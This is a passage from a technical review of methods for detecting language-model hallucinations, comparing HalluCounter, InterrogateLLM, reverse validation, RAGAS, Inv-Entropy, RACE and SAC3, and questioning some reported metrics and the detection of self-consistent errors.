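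In the summary tables as printed, adding the query scores to the agreement scores appears to raise BERT's AUC by an average of 11 points across the six models and two datasets. With the columns swapped back, the average gain is 2 points, close to that of the tree-based classifier. TinyLlama again benefits most, gaining 8 points on *Jeopardy!* and 10 on Kaggle. None of the other five models gains anything on Kaggle.

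In the corrected figures for Llama 3 70B on *Jeopardy!*, BERT reached 0.67 with the query scores alone, 0.48 with the agreement scores alone, and 0.53 with both. Adding the agreement scores to the query scores made BERT do worse, perhaps because it had learned from other questions that agreement is a good sign.

### Measures that don't fit their names

The comparison with other detectors also reports balanced accuracy. On Kaggle, balanced accuracy equals F1 to three decimal places for all nine detectors. Nine matches are very unlikely to happen by chance, so one column was probably copied from the other.

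For TinyLlama's answers to MathQA problems, the appendix lists a balanced accuracy of 1 but an AUC of 0.66. A balanced accuracy of 1 would mean that every verdict was right, so the classifier's ranking should also have been perfect, with an AUC of 1.

The numbers make sense if the column is really the area under the precision-recall curve. Consider the BERT classifiers on the human-labelled geography clues, where several had an AUC of 0.50. All of them had a "balanced accuracy" of 0.40, but some had an F1 of 0.23 and others 0.45. Suppose that 40% of the responses are hallucinations and that F1 is an average over both classes, weighted by their size. A classifier that flags everything would then score

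0.4 × (2 × 0.4) / (1 + 0.4) = 0.23

and one that flags nothing would score

0.6 × (2 × 0.6) / (1 + 0.6) = 0.45.

Both match the published figures. The area under the precision-recall curve would be 0.40, the chance level, in both cases. True balanced accuracy would be 0.50.

If this is right, HalluCounter's "balanced accuracy" of 0.83 on *Jeopardy!* is not comparable with SelfCheckGPT's 0.687. The other detectors' figures look like real balanced accuracy, since detectors that rank no better than chance score almost exactly 0.50. The paper's F1 would also differ from the usual F1, which is calculated only for the flagged class. AUC is the safest of the three metrics for judging what the query adds, and HalluCounter's advantage over SelfCheckGPT is smallest on AUC.

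### Adding the text of the question and answer

BERT improved much more when it received the text of the question and response along with the six scores. For the mixture of six models, its AUC rose from 0.85 to 0.90 on *Jeopardy!* and from 0.75 to 0.83 on Kaggle. This may be because the query contains useful information that the NLI scores don't capture.

The gain is hard to interpret because the question and response are supplied together, and Urlana and colleagues didn't test either one alone. The improvement could come from the wording of the answers. BERT could also be predicting how hard a question is rather than checking whether the answer fits it. Averaging the AUCs by subject means BERT can't raise its score by telling maths from general knowledge, but it could still learn that certain kinds of maths problem, or clues about certain kinds of song, tend to produce wrong answers.

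The advantage also depends on who supplied the labels. The mixture and the human-labelled set both contain responses from several models, but they give different results:

| Test set | Labels | Tree-based, six scores | BERT, six scores and text | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Jeopardy!*, mixture | Qwen | 0.83 | 0.90 | +7 |
| *Jeopardy!*, human-labelled | People | 0.84 | 0.82 | −2 |
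| Kaggle, mixture | Qwen | 0.73 | 0.83 | +10 |
| Kaggle, human-labelled | People | 0.70 | 0.76 | +6 |

One possible reason is that BERT learned patterns in Qwen's labels from the text, which would help only when Qwen also labelled the test. Something about the human-labelled set may also have hurt BERT's performance, since its versions without text did no better than chance on it. The remaining advantage on the human-labelled Kaggle questions comes entirely from maths, where the text-reading classifier leads by 15 points on MathQA and 17 on MathQSA. It ties on science and trails by 7 points on general knowledge.

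In the human-labelled results, the tree-based classifier did at least as well on factual questions as the text-reading version, without using the text of the question or answer. These results therefore give little support for Urlana and colleagues' recommendation to start with the text-reading version on such questions.

### Other questions and other tasks

Urlana and colleagues tested whether a classifier works on questions unlike those in its training data. They trained it on one dataset and tested it on the other. The classifier trained on Kaggle questions had an AUC of 0.79 on *Jeopardy!* clues, slightly below the 0.82 of the one trained on *Jeopardy!*. On Kaggle questions, the classifier trained on *Jeopardy!* had an AUC of 0.80, higher than the 0.76 of the one trained on Kaggle.

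This is encouraging, because it suggests that HalluCounter's accuracy doesn't depend entirely on seeing similar questions in training. But the same six models wrote the responses for both datasets, so the test doesn't show whether a classifier would work on responses from a model not seen in training. The result for Kaggle is also suspicious. The classifier trained on *Jeopardy!* has a higher F1 and AUC than the one trained on Kaggle, but its "balanced accuracy" is 0.61, compared with 0.82. Whatever that column measures, such a large drop alongside two improvements suggests that the scores may not come from the same test questions or averaging method.

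HaluEval, a benchmark from 2023, covers summaries and dialogue as well as question answering. The published paper gives one accuracy figure for each task, while the preprint gives two, under the headings "Jeopardy" and "Kaggle", which presumably name the training data:

| HaluEval task | SelfCheckGPT | HalluCounter, published | HalluCounter, "Jeopardy" | HalluCounter, "Kaggle" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
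| Summarisation | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Question answering | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Dialogue | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.90 |

The published column appears to give the better classifier's figure for each task, but a user would have to choose one classifier in advance. The one trained on *Jeopardy!* would have done slightly worse than SelfCheckGPT on summaries. The lead on the other two tasks is large with either classifier. However, HaluEval comes with ready-made answers, and Urlana and colleagues don't explain how they obtained several responses to compare.

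Neither the cross-dataset test nor HaluEval includes a version of HalluCounter without the query, so we can't tell whether the small gain from the query scores holds when the subject changes. It might not, since in the white-box experiments by Yao and colleagues, giving a classifier a representation of the question helped when training and test questions came from the same field and hurt when they didn't. HalluCounter's query scores contain much less detail about the topic, so they may transfer better.

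The estimate of a few points depends mainly on one team's experiments with six older models. Independent replications of HalluCounter are hard to find, as are other studies that compare the same detector with and without query-response NLI scores, though some may exist.

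## Are there better ways to check an answer against its question?

The simplest alternative to NLI is to measure how close the question and answer are in meaning. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings measures their similarity. A cosine of 1 means the embeddings point in the same direction, and 0 means they are unrelated. This check takes little compute because it needs no further responses from the language model.

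It is also a poor detector of hallucinations. Yehuda, Malkiel and colleagues (2024) tested it in *InterrogateLLM* with two embedding models, using questions about film casts and books' authors and publication years. For answers from three language models, the AUC ranged from 0.53 to 0.77. With thresholds chosen in advance, balanced accuracy was between 0.49 and 0.52, about the same as guessing.

A wrong answer is usually about the same subject as the right one, so it is hard to detect by its similarity to the question. "Ulm" and "Munich" are both German cities and are probably about equally close to "Where was Einstein born?" The threshold was also a problem. For one embedding model it was 0.91, which separates pairs of similar questions from dissimilar ones, but even a right answer is rarely that close to its question.

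The same check did well on capital cities, with an AUC of 0.95 to 0.97 for answers from two sizes of Llama 2. The similarity score may reflect some factual knowledge, because an embedding model may place "France" and "Paris" close together when they often appear together in text. But the wrong answers may also have been unusually easy to spot. The larger model got 60% of the capitals wrong, compared with 25% for the smaller one, which suggests that many of the larger model's answers were malformed or off topic.

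### Guessing the question from the answer

Yehuda and colleagues' method, InterrogateLLM, has a model reconstruct the question from the answer. The reconstructions should match the original question if the answer is correct, but are likely to differ from it if the answer is invented.

The method needs a few-shot prompt, which is a list of example questions and answers that shows the model what to do. The model reads the examples and answers the user's question. InterrogateLLM then reverses the examples, so that each answer comes before its question, and adds the new answer at the end. The model continues the pattern by writing a question. It does this K times, and an embedding model compares each reconstructed question with the original question Q. If C is the cosine similarity and Q₁, …, Q_K are the reconstructions, the score is

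similarity = [C(Q, Q₁) + C(Q, Q₂) + … + C(Q, Q_K)] / K.

InterrogateLLM flags the answer if this average is below 0.91. One sentence in the paper states the rule backwards, but the algorithm is clear. Yehuda and colleagues set K to 5 and raised the temperature with each attempt, from 0.6 to 0.92, to get more varied guesses.

Suppose a user asks "What actors played in the 1988 movie Salt Road?", about an invented film. Here are made-up results for two possible answers:

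| Answer | Films named in the reconstructed questions | Similarities | Average | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The real cast | *Salt Road* four times, its sequel once | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00, 1.00, 0.94 | 0.99 | Passed |
| An invented cast | Five other films | 0.90, 0.88, 0.91, 0.87, 0.89 | 0.89 | Flagged |

The similarities for the invented cast are still high because every reconstruction follows the same template, with only the title and year changed. The gap between right and wrong answers can therefore be narrow, and a threshold that works for one kind of question may not work for another. This could explain the method's low F1 on *Jeopardy!* clues in HalluCounter's rerun.

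Yehuda and colleagues tested the method on 3,000 films and 3,000 books. They counted a cast list as a hallucination if its overlap with the true cast, meaning the number of shared names divided by the number of names on either list, was below 80%. Here are the AUCs, beside those of SelfCheckGPT's prompt variant:

| Model that answered | Model that reconstructed the question | Films | SelfCheckGPT, films | Books | SelfCheckGPT, books |
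|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | GPT-3 | 0.817 | 0.782 | 0.709 | 0.685 |
| GPT-3 | All three | 0.818 | 0.782 | 0.710 | 0.685 |
| Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 7B | 0.823 | 0.820 | 0.761 | 0.784 |
| Llama 2 7B | All three | 0.874 | 0.820 | 0.822 | 0.784 |
| Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 13B | 0.801 | 0.794 | 0.771 | 0.751 |
| Llama 2 13B | All three | 0.842 | 0.794 | 0.807 | 0.751 |

InterrogateLLM's highest AUC, 0.874, was for Llama 2 7B's film answers, and it required three reconstructing models. With Llama 2 7B as the only reconstructing model, the method barely beat SelfCheckGPT on films and did worse on books. Some of its advantage on the Llama answers therefore came from using other models, though SelfCheckGPT also used another model, GPT-3, to judge whether its samples agreed.

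Repeating the reconstruction helped a little. For GPT-3's film answers, the AUC was 0.755 with one reconstruction, 0.790 with five at the same temperature and 0.817 with five at rising temperatures. Across all model combinations, though, raising the temperature added only 1 point on films and made little difference on books.

These results are now mainly of historical interest, since GPT-3 got 37% of the film questions wrong and Llama 2 7B got 87% wrong. *CHORD* (Deng, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested InterrogateLLM with two somewhat newer models, Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B, on seven benchmarks, including trivia, mathematics and programming. InterrogateLLM's average AUCs were 0.707 and 0.716, about 0.01 above semantic entropy on each model. It was ahead in 11 of the 14 comparisons, and its biggest lead on both models was for short programs, perhaps because a program often makes clear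 what it does. *CHORD* counts "I don't know" as truthful, which probably hurts InterrogateLLM, because the question can't be reconstructed from a refusal.

In their comparison of detectors, Urlana and colleagues list InterrogateLLM as a "response-consistency" method, alongside SelfCheckGPT. This is misleading, because InterrogateLLM samples questions from a single answer and compares them with the user's question. It never compares the answer with other sampled answers. Urlana and colleagues describe it correctly elsewhere, as a method of asking the reverse question. The label matters because they present HalluCounter as adding a link between query and response that earlier methods lacked. InterrogateLLM already tested that link, so HalluCounter's higher F1 than InterrogateLLM cannot be evidence for including the query.

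### When reconstruction fails

Yehuda and colleagues report three kinds of failure, one of which occurs when an answer fits many questions. A reply of "1932" could answer thousands of questions, so the reconstructed questions may not match the original even if the bridge did open in 1932.

A model can also make the same mistake in both directions. If it wrongly associates a cast with a film, it may name that film when given the cast. Using several models reduced this problem, presumably because they don't all share the same false associations.

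Partly true answers are also hard to check. If a model lists a film's whole cast and adds one actor who wasn't in it, the film is still easy to recognise. The experiment barely tested this weakness, because its labelling rule counted an answer with ten correct names and one invented one as correct (an overlap of 10/11, or 91%).

The few-shot examples can help or hurt. Suppose a question asks for Australia's largest city and the answer is "Canberra", which an ordinary alignment check would pass. Without examples, a model given "Canberra" would probably generate a question about Australia's capital, and the mismatch would reveal the error. But if all the examples ask for a country's largest city, the model is likely to continue the pattern and generate the original question, which would hide the error. Examples can also help, because without them the correct answer, "Sydney", might lead to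 a question about the Opera House and be flagged as wrong.

A further problem is that reconstructing the question tests factual knowledge only if the answer leaves out something the model must supply. A full-sentence answer such as "Canberra is the largest city in Australia" contains the whole question, so a model can reconstruct the question without knowing anything about Australia. In the film test, the example answers listed actors without repeating the film's title, so the model had to recall which film they belonged to.

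### Hiding the subject of a passage

*A New Benchmark and Reverse Validation Method for Passage-level Hallucination Detection* (Yang, Sun and Wan, 2023) avoids this problem by removing the subject's name. Its method, reverse validation, checks passages about a single person, place or thing. A language model first turns the passage into a question whose answer is the subject, without naming it. In a separate request, the model answers the question, and software checks whether the reply is the subject's exact name.

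For the invented engineer Ellen Marsh, the question might be "Which engineer was born in Leeds in 1911 and designed the Harrow Bridge?" If the model names someone else or finds nobody, the method flags the passage. In a second version, the model turns the passage into a list of features, looks for something that matches them, and estimates the percentage of features it satisfies. This version accepts the passage only if the name is right and the match is above 90%.

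To test the method, Yang and colleagues had ChatGPT write short encyclopedia articles on 100 subjects with few Google results, 100 with a moderate number and 100 with many. Human annotators found at least one false or unverifiable statement in 40, 24 and 14 of the articles, respectively, which fits the idea that models hallucinate more about subjects they have rarely encountered.

The feature-list version had an F1 of 0.59 and the question version 0.52, compared with 0.41 for flagging every article. The precision and recall of the feature-list version imply that it flagged 125 articles, of which 60 contained errors, and missed another 18 with errors. Its F1 was lower, at 0.42, on the most widely covered subjects, though errors were also rarer there. SelfCheckGPT flagged almost every article and scored only 0.41, but this was its BERTScore variant, one of the weaker ones, with a threshold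 tuned on the GPT-3 biographies.

Many of the false alarms occurred because names had to match exactly. The model replied "Max Emanuel, Elector of Bavaria" when the subject was "Maximilian II Emanuel", and "Jordan" when it was "History of Jordan". When Yang and colleagues had a language model judge whether the names matched, precision rose but recall fell significantly.

The method also failed to detect outdated facts. ChatGPT wrote that the National Hockey League had 31 teams, although a 32nd had joined in 2021. The model still identified the league from the description because its training data contained the old number.

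Reverse validation needs only two further requests to the model. The question version took an average of 2.7 seconds per article, compared with 122 seconds for SelfCheckGPT. The checking model doesn't have to be the one that wrote the text. When Llama 2 7B replaced ChatGPT as the checker, F1 for the question version fell only from 0.52 to 0.51.

However, it uses the query only to test whether the details in a passage identify the subject the user named. If the user asked when Marsh was born and received an accurate account of her bridges, the passage would still pass because it identifies her.

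### Measuring relevance without truth

*Ragas* (Es, James and colleagues, 2023) uses almost the same calculation as InterrogateLLM for a different purpose. The software evaluates retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system finds relevant passages in a collection of documents and gives them to a language model before it answers. To compute one of the software's scores, answer relevance, a language model writes n questions that the answer might be responding to. The score is the average cosine similarity between these questions and the user's question.

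Es and colleagues state that this score does not take factual accuracy into account, but Yehuda and colleagues treat low similarity as a sign of hallucination. Both descriptions can be right, because the same calculation mostly measures relevance when the answers are full sentences, which often repeat the question, but partly measures knowledge when they are bare answers such as a list of actors.

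RAGAS scores faithfulness and answer relevance separately. Faithfulness is the share of an answer's claims that the retrieved passages support, so it needs a source document. The answer-relevance score needs only the question and answer, so a detector without a source could use it.

Es and colleagues tested the relevance score on questions about 50 Wikipedia pages. ChatGPT answered each question twice, once normally and once with instructions to leave the answer incomplete. In 78% of cases, the score was higher for the answer that human annotators preferred, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The annotators agreed with each other in about 90% of cases. The test was small and compared complete answers with incomplete ones, so it doesn't show how well the score detects answers on the wrong subject.

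Developers still use the score. *ragR* (2026) describes a version for the programming language R, as one of four scores that together help developers tell retrieval failures from failures in the answer itself. *Evaluating Chunking Strategies for Retrieval-Augmented Generation on Academic Texts* (2026) combines relevance and faithfulness into a single score, so that a confident but unsupported answer cannot do well on relevance alone.

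### Asking a model directly

An even simpler approach is to ask a language model whether the response answers the question. This takes a single request, and the model can output an explanation with its verdict.

Early results were discouraging. When Es and colleagues asked ChatGPT to rate the relevance of each answer from 0 to 10, its ratings agreed with the annotators' preference 52% of the time. When they showed it both answers and asked which was more relevant, its choice matched the annotators' 40% of the time. With only 50 questions, neither result is clearly different from guessing.

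Training a model to check answers against questions can help. *ARES* (2023) presents a system that trains separate judges for answer relevance, faithfulness and the relevance of the retrieved passages, using questions and answers that a language model generates. On average, its judge of answer relevance was 14.4 percentage points more accurate than RAGAS.

Asking whether an answer is *true* is a different and harder test. Yang and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether each of the 300 articles contained false information, and it labelled every one factual, including the 78 with errors. Deng and colleagues tested models' stated confidence in their own answers and found an average AUC of 0.525 for both Llama models. A model that treats a falsehood as true when it writes an answer will often do the same when asked to check it.

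A model can judge relevance without knowing the answer. It can tell that "Ulm" doesn't answer "When was Einstein born?" even if it doesn't know when or where he was born. The poor results for relevance come from the ChatGPT of 2023, and current models would probably do much better, especially on such obvious mismatches. For a long request with several conditions, asking about each condition separately would probably work better than asking for one overall rating, as Hao and colleagues found with Constraint Score.

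### Rewording the question

*Inv-Entropy* (Song, Ji and colleagues, 2025) takes the query into account by varying it. ChatGPT writes nine paraphrases of the user's question, and the model under test answers each of the ten versions several times. A reliable model should give similar answers to questions that mean the same thing.

Song and colleagues call their method "inverse" because it considers which questions could have led to a given answer. It does not ask a model to reconstruct any. Instead, it compares the ten questions with one another and ten answers, one to each question, with one another. It divides each similarity between two questions by the first question's total similarity to all ten, itself included, which gives a table of probabilities, Pₓ. The answers give a similar table, P_y. Multiplying the tables gives

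P = P_y Pₓ

and the uncertainty score is

−[P(1,1) ln P(1,1) + P(2,2) ln P(2,2) + … + P(10,10) ln P(10,10)].

P(i, i) is the chance that a short random walk starting at answer i ends at question i. The walk moves to an answer chosen according to similarity, switches to the question that produced it, and then moves to a question also chosen according to similarity. The final score averages over many random selections from the repeated answers.

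Suppose any two of the ten questions have a similarity of 0.8. If all ten answers are identical, every P(i, i) is 0.1 and the score is 2.30. If the answers have nothing in common, every P(i, i) is 1/(1 + 9 × 0.8), or 0.12, and the score rises to 2.57. Ten copies of "It is a steel bridge" would score 2.30 whatever the user had asked. The method never compares a question with an answer, so it is another test of consistency and cannot measure alignment.

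Rewording the question still provides information that ordinary sampling doesn't. If a model misreads a question only in a certain wording, it may answer the paraphrases correctly, and those answers would disagree with its answer to the original.

On five sets of questions, GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers gave these AUCs:

| Method | TriviaQA | SciQ | Natural Questions | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
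| Inv-Entropy | 0.788 | 0.740 | 0.703 | 0.780 | 0.695 |
| Same method, not inverted | 0.786 | 0.681 | 0.669 | 0.710 | 0.650 |
| Inv-Entropy, one answer per question | 0.743 | 0.720 | 0.659 | 0.604 | 0.677 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.579 | 0.679 | 0.661 | 0.518 | 0.589 |

The non-inverted version uses the probability of an answer given a question. Inverting it raised the AUC on all five datasets, by an average of 4 points, but most of the AUCs have a margin of error of 5 or 6 points, so the gain is uncertain. Asking each question only once saved many requests and usually lowered the AUC by 2 to 5 points, but on MMLU's multiple-choice questions it fell by 18. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the amount of computing the method needs may limit its use.

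### Checking the answer against the reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, so a detector can compare the reasoning as well as the answers. Wang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Evaluation of Answer and Reasoning Consistency for Hallucination Detection*, ask a model "Robert Smith founded the multinational company headquartered in what city?" Three of its four answers are New York. But the model names different companies in its reasoning, including Ogilvy and Smith Barney, so the agreement is partly a coincidence.

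Their detector, RACE, starts from an identity in information theory. If R is the reasoning, A the answer and Q the question, then

H(R, A | Q) = H(R | Q) + H(A | Q) − I(R, A | Q).

H is entropy, and I is mutual information, which measures how strongly the reasoning and answer depend on each other. A model is more likely to be guessing if its reasoning varies, its answers vary, or the two are only weakly related.

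RACE takes one main response at temperature 0 and five samples at temperature 1. A smaller language model extracts the essential steps from each piece of reasoning. RACE then adds up four scores:

- **Reasoning disagreement:** how far the samples' reasoning contradicts the steps of the main response, according to an NLI model.
- **Answer uncertainty:** a variant of semantic entropy called SINdex, which also considers how similar the answers within each cluster are.
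- **Poor alignment:** how uncertain the smaller model is about each token of the sampled answers when it has read the question and the main reasoning.
- **Discarded material:** the share of the names and other entities in the original reasoning that do not appear in the extracted steps.

RACE had the highest AUC in 27 of 28 combinations of seven reasoning models and four datasets. Wang and colleagues also tested each score alone and removed each in turn, using questions from HotpotQA. Here are the AUCs, averaged over five models:

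| Score | Used alone | RACE without it |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning disagreement | 0.773 | 0.764 |
| Answer uncertainty | 0.756 | 0.780 |
| Poor alignment | 0.685 | 0.785 |
| Discarded material | 0.555 | 0.787 |
| All four | 0.790 | – |

Alignment is informative on its own, but adding it to the other three scores improves detection by only half a point. Reasoning disagreement matters most, and for one of the five models it did slightly better alone than the full detector. When Wang and colleagues chose the best weights for the scores on four combinations of model and dataset, alignment got the largest weight in three and tied for the largest in the fourth. These weights don't measure importance, because the scores are on different scales and one with small values needs a large weight to have any effect.

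RACE measures alignment between the reasoning and the answer, not between the query and the answer. Asked when Einstein was born, a model could misread "when" as "where", reason carefully about his birthplace and answer "Ulm". The reasoning would support the answer, so the score would be good. The small gain resembles the one from HalluCounter's query scores, but it comes from a different comparison. RACE also works best when the detector can read the model's full reasoning, which some companies hide or summarise.

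### What each check catches and costs

A single check of relevance needs far fewer requests than a new set of samples. This table leaves out the request that produced the original answer:

| Check | Extra requests to a language model | Likely to catch | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding similarity | None | Answers about another subject | Wrong answers about the right subject |
| InterrogateLLM | 5, or 15 with three models | Bare answers that the model doesn't associate with the question | Partly true answers, and sentences that repeat the question |
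| Reverse validation | 2 | Invented details about obscure subjects | Outdated facts, and true passages that don't answer the question |
| RAGAS answer relevance | One for each reconstructed question | Incomplete or off-topic answers | False answers that fit the question |
| Direct question about relevance | 1 | Refusals and answers of the wrong type | False answers that fit the question |
| Inv-Entropy | 9 more answers at the least, plus the paraphrasing | Answers that depend on the wording | Errors and non-answers that survive rewording |
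| RACE | 5 more responses, plus 6 extractions by a smaller model | Agreement that rests on conflicting reasoning | Errors with consistent reasoning |

The number of requests is only a rough measure of computation, because a reconstructed question is much shorter than a full response with reasoning. In one test, RACE took 46 seconds per question, compared with 31 seconds for a single response, but the computer generated the samples in parallel, so the computation would have grown by much more than the time did.

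For an open model, the option that takes the least computation may be to compare the model's internal representations of the question and answer. The white-box classifier by Yao and colleagues needs one pass through the model, which takes under 2% of the computation used to generate the answer. When the training and test questions came from the same field, the version that includes the question beat SINdex with ten samples on all 16 combinations of model and dataset. But the classifier needs labelled answers for training.

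For someone who already samples several answers, the easiest check to add is to ask a model directly whether an answer is relevant to the question. This takes one request and looks for irrelevant answers, which a comparison of samples can miss if the samples agree. InterrogateLLM can also catch some false answers that fit the question, but it may wrongly flag correct ones such as "1932". Neither Yehuda and colleagues nor Es and colleagues measured how much their scores would add to a detector that already compares samples, so the gain is unknown.

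## Which errors survive when the answers agree and fit the question?

If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, and the answer is of the kind the question asks for, neither comparing the samples nor checking them against the question will reveal the error. For example, a model might always answer "Canberra" when asked for Australia's largest city. To catch such an error, a detector needs outside knowledge, such as a second model or labeled examples.

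### Errors that every sample repeats

Tan and colleagues start from the answer a model gives at temperature 0, written r₀, and draw k more samples at a higher temperature. The answer is a self-consistent error if it is wrong and

r₁ ≡ r₂ ≡ … ≡ r_k ≡ r₀

where ≡ means that two answers entail each other. Any other wrong answer is an inconsistent error. They drew 15 samples at a temperature of 0.5, so a single dissenting sample made an error inconsistent. With more samples or a higher temperature, some of the self-consistent errors would probably have become inconsistent too.

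Tan and colleagues counted inconsistent and self-consistent errors on science and trivia questions in nine open models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more, so self-consistent errors made up a larger share of their mistakes. The researchers did not establish the cause, but they suggested misconceptions common in the training data or biases from later training.

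To see which detectors can find these errors, they built one test set whose wrong answers were all self-consistent and another whose wrong answers were all inconsistent. Here are the AUCs, averaged over four models and two datasets:

| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.79 | 0.66 |
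| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Classifier on the model's activations, trained on the other dataset | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| The same, with a second model's activations | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| Classifier on the model's activations, trained on the same dataset | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| The same, with a second model's activations | 0.94 | 0.86 |

Semantic entropy does poorly on self-consistent errors largely because of how they are defined. Unanimous answers get the lowest possible entropy, while some correct answers vary and get higher entropy. The white-box classifiers' results are more informative because the definition doesn't involve the activations these classifiers use. They lost 10 to 14 points on self-consistent errors, so the activations for these errors also look more like those for correct answers than other errors' activations do.

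How common repeated errors are depends on how strictly they are defined. In *The Detectability Gap*, Darshan, A and colleagues (2026) drew three samples per question and called an error repeated if at least two answers matched. By this looser definition, 59% to 77% of the hallucinations from Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B were repeated errors, compared with 16% to 30% for Dream 7B, which generates text by filling in masked words.

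Disagreement among the samples had an AUC of 0.34 to 0.55 on repeated errors and 0.80 to 0.96 on other errors. Darshan and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison is circular, because agreement both defines the groups and produces the score. The gap shrank to between 0.13 and 0.29 when they instead measured variation in the wording of whole responses, but it remained for every model and dataset.

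Reasoning seems to make the remaining errors more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested two sizes of Qwen3, a model whose reasoning users can switch on or off without changing its weights. Each version answered 1,171 problems eight times. If n of the answers to a problem are wrong, and n_a of those give the particular wrong answer a, the chance that two randomly chosen wrong answers match is

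C = Σ n_a(n_a − 1) / [n(n − 1)]

where the sum runs over the different wrong answers. With six wrong answers, of which four are "12" and two are "15", C is (4 × 3 + 2 × 1) / (6 × 5), or 0.47.

Switching reasoning on raised the average of C in all ten comparisons, across five benchmarks and both model sizes. For the larger model, it rose from 0.30 to 0.49 on a set of maths problems and from 0.61 to 0.74 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. The average still rose when Althoubi compared only problems that both versions got wrong at least twice. Reasoning also made the models more accurate. The share of problems on which fewer than half the answers were correct fell from 37% to 14%. A user of a reasoning model would therefore see fewer errors, but sampling would be less likely to reveal those that remained.

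High agreement can be a poor sign of correctness even in a large commercial model. In Ding (2026), *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 80% of its 50 samples for 77% of the GPQA results. Of those majority answers, 48% were wrong. The error rate was 36% for Claude Opus 4.7, on a smaller test with ten samples per question. The questions are very hard and have few possible answers, so the error rates would be lower in ordinary use.

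*Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) compares the average scores of several detectors, including one based on SelfCheckGPT. The scores differed clearly between answers that depended on the prompt and those that didn't, but much less between correct and incorrect answers.

### The "Goldfinger" error

In their error analysis of HalluCounter, Urlana and colleagues give an example that nearly meets the definition of a self-consistent error. The clue calls an old record that people still enjoy "an oldie but this", and the correct answer is "goodie". Of the ten samples, five were "Goldfinger", three were "gold", one was "goldmine" and one was "Goldfish Crackers". HalluCounter classified the set as not hallucinated and chose "Goldfinger" as the best response.

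If a detector treated these as four distinct meanings, the discrete semantic entropy would be 1.17 nats, compared with 0.90 for the ten answers about the bridge. The samples therefore contained evidence of guessing, but HalluCounter did not use it, perhaps because its NLI model compares the answers without the clue.

Urlana and colleagues call this category of error "complete inconsistency". They probably mean that all the responses are inconsistent with the correct answer, since their next category, "partial inconsistency", covers cases where wrong responses outnumber right ones. They also write in their limitations section that HalluCounter may perform poorly when every response is hallucinated.

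They checked 500 examples from each of four test sets by hand. Here is how often HalluCounter failed in this way, beside the total for all five kinds of error:

| Test set | "Complete inconsistency" | All errors |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, *Jeopardy!* | 21.4% | 23.4% |
| Llama 3 70B, Kaggle | 5.2% | 14.2% |
| Human-labelled, *Jeopardy!* | 8.4% | 16.6% |
| Human-labelled, Kaggle | 11.4% | 19.6% |

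This was the largest category in three of the four sets, and it accounted for about nine-tenths of the errors for Llama 3 70B on *Jeopardy!*. The category also includes sets of differing wrong answers, like the one for "goodie", so the percentages are not rates of self-consistent errors. But Llama 3 70B's responses to *Jeopardy!* clues led to unanimous votes, so in many of its 107 cases it probably repeated the same wrong answer every time.

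### Changing the question and the model

*SAC3* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) tries to disrupt false agreement by rewording the question and asking a second model. A language model first rewords the question k times, and a separate prompt filters out any versions whose meaning has changed. The model under test answers the reworded questions, and the second model, called the verifier, answers both the original and the reworded ones.

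SAC3 then compares each new question and answer with the original question and answer. A language model judges whether the two pairs mean the same thing, which counts as 0 if they do and 1 if they don't. Including the questions matters because "yes" to one wording can mean the same as "no" to another. The final score is

Z = Z_Q + λ(Z_M + Z_QM)

where Z_Q is the average for the original model on the reworded questions, Z_M is the average for the verifier on the original question, and Z_QM is the average for the verifier on the reworded ones. The weight λ is normally 1, so the score runs from 0 to 3.

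In the paper's example, a model is asked whether 3691 is prime and says no, claiming it is divisible by 7 and 13. Asked again, it still says no, though one sample gives the factors as 7 and 19. An ordinary consistency check on the verdict therefore misses the error. But 3691 is prime, and the model answers correctly when the question is rephrased as "Is the number 3691 prime?" or "Can 3691 only be divided by 1 and 3691?" The verifier also answers correctly every time. All three averages are therefore 1, and the original answer gets the maximum score of 3.

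SAC3 had an AUC of 0.994 on questions about prime numbers and 0.970 on questions about whether a US senator from a given state attended a given college. On two sets of open-ended questions, its AUCs were 0.880 and 0.772, which were 13.8 and 6.7 points higher than those of a check that only repeated the original question.

The results on open-ended questions are more useful than those on the prime test. Every number in the prime test was prime, and the hallucinated answers were prewritten statements that the number was not prime. A rule that flagged every "no" would have scored 1.0 without doing any arithmetic. The test does show that rewording a question can change a model's answer, but it doesn't measure how well SAC3 would do on a mixture of prime and composite numbers.

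The order of the options in a multiple-choice question can have a similar effect to its wording. When Ding shuffled the options of 48 GPQA questions, GPT-4.1's majority answer kept the same content across the orders for only 56% of the questions, and the smaller GPT-4.1 mini's did so for 35%. Some of the agreement among samples therefore came from a preference for certain positions, which repeating the question in its original form would not reveal.

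Tan and colleagues use a second model differently. Their verifier doesn't answer the question at all. It reads the question together with the first model's answer, and a small classifier judges the answer from the verifier's activations. A second classifier does the same with the first model's activations, and the combined score is

(1 − λ) × s₁ + λ × s₂

where s₁ comes from the first model, s₂ comes from the verifier, and a set of labelled examples determines λ. Adding the verifier raised the average AUC on self-consistent errors by 8 points when the classifier had trained on the other dataset, and by 6 points when it had trained on the same one.

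Detection improved more with a larger verifier. For science answers from Qwen2.5 7B, the first model's activations alone gave an AUC of 0.825. Two verifiers with about 3 billion parameters raised it to 0.836 and 0.845, while Llama 3.1 70B raised it to 0.879. With Qwen2.5 72B as the verifier, the best λ was 1, which means the combined score did not use the first model's activations. Much of the benefit may therefore come from using a verifier with more knowledge than the first model.

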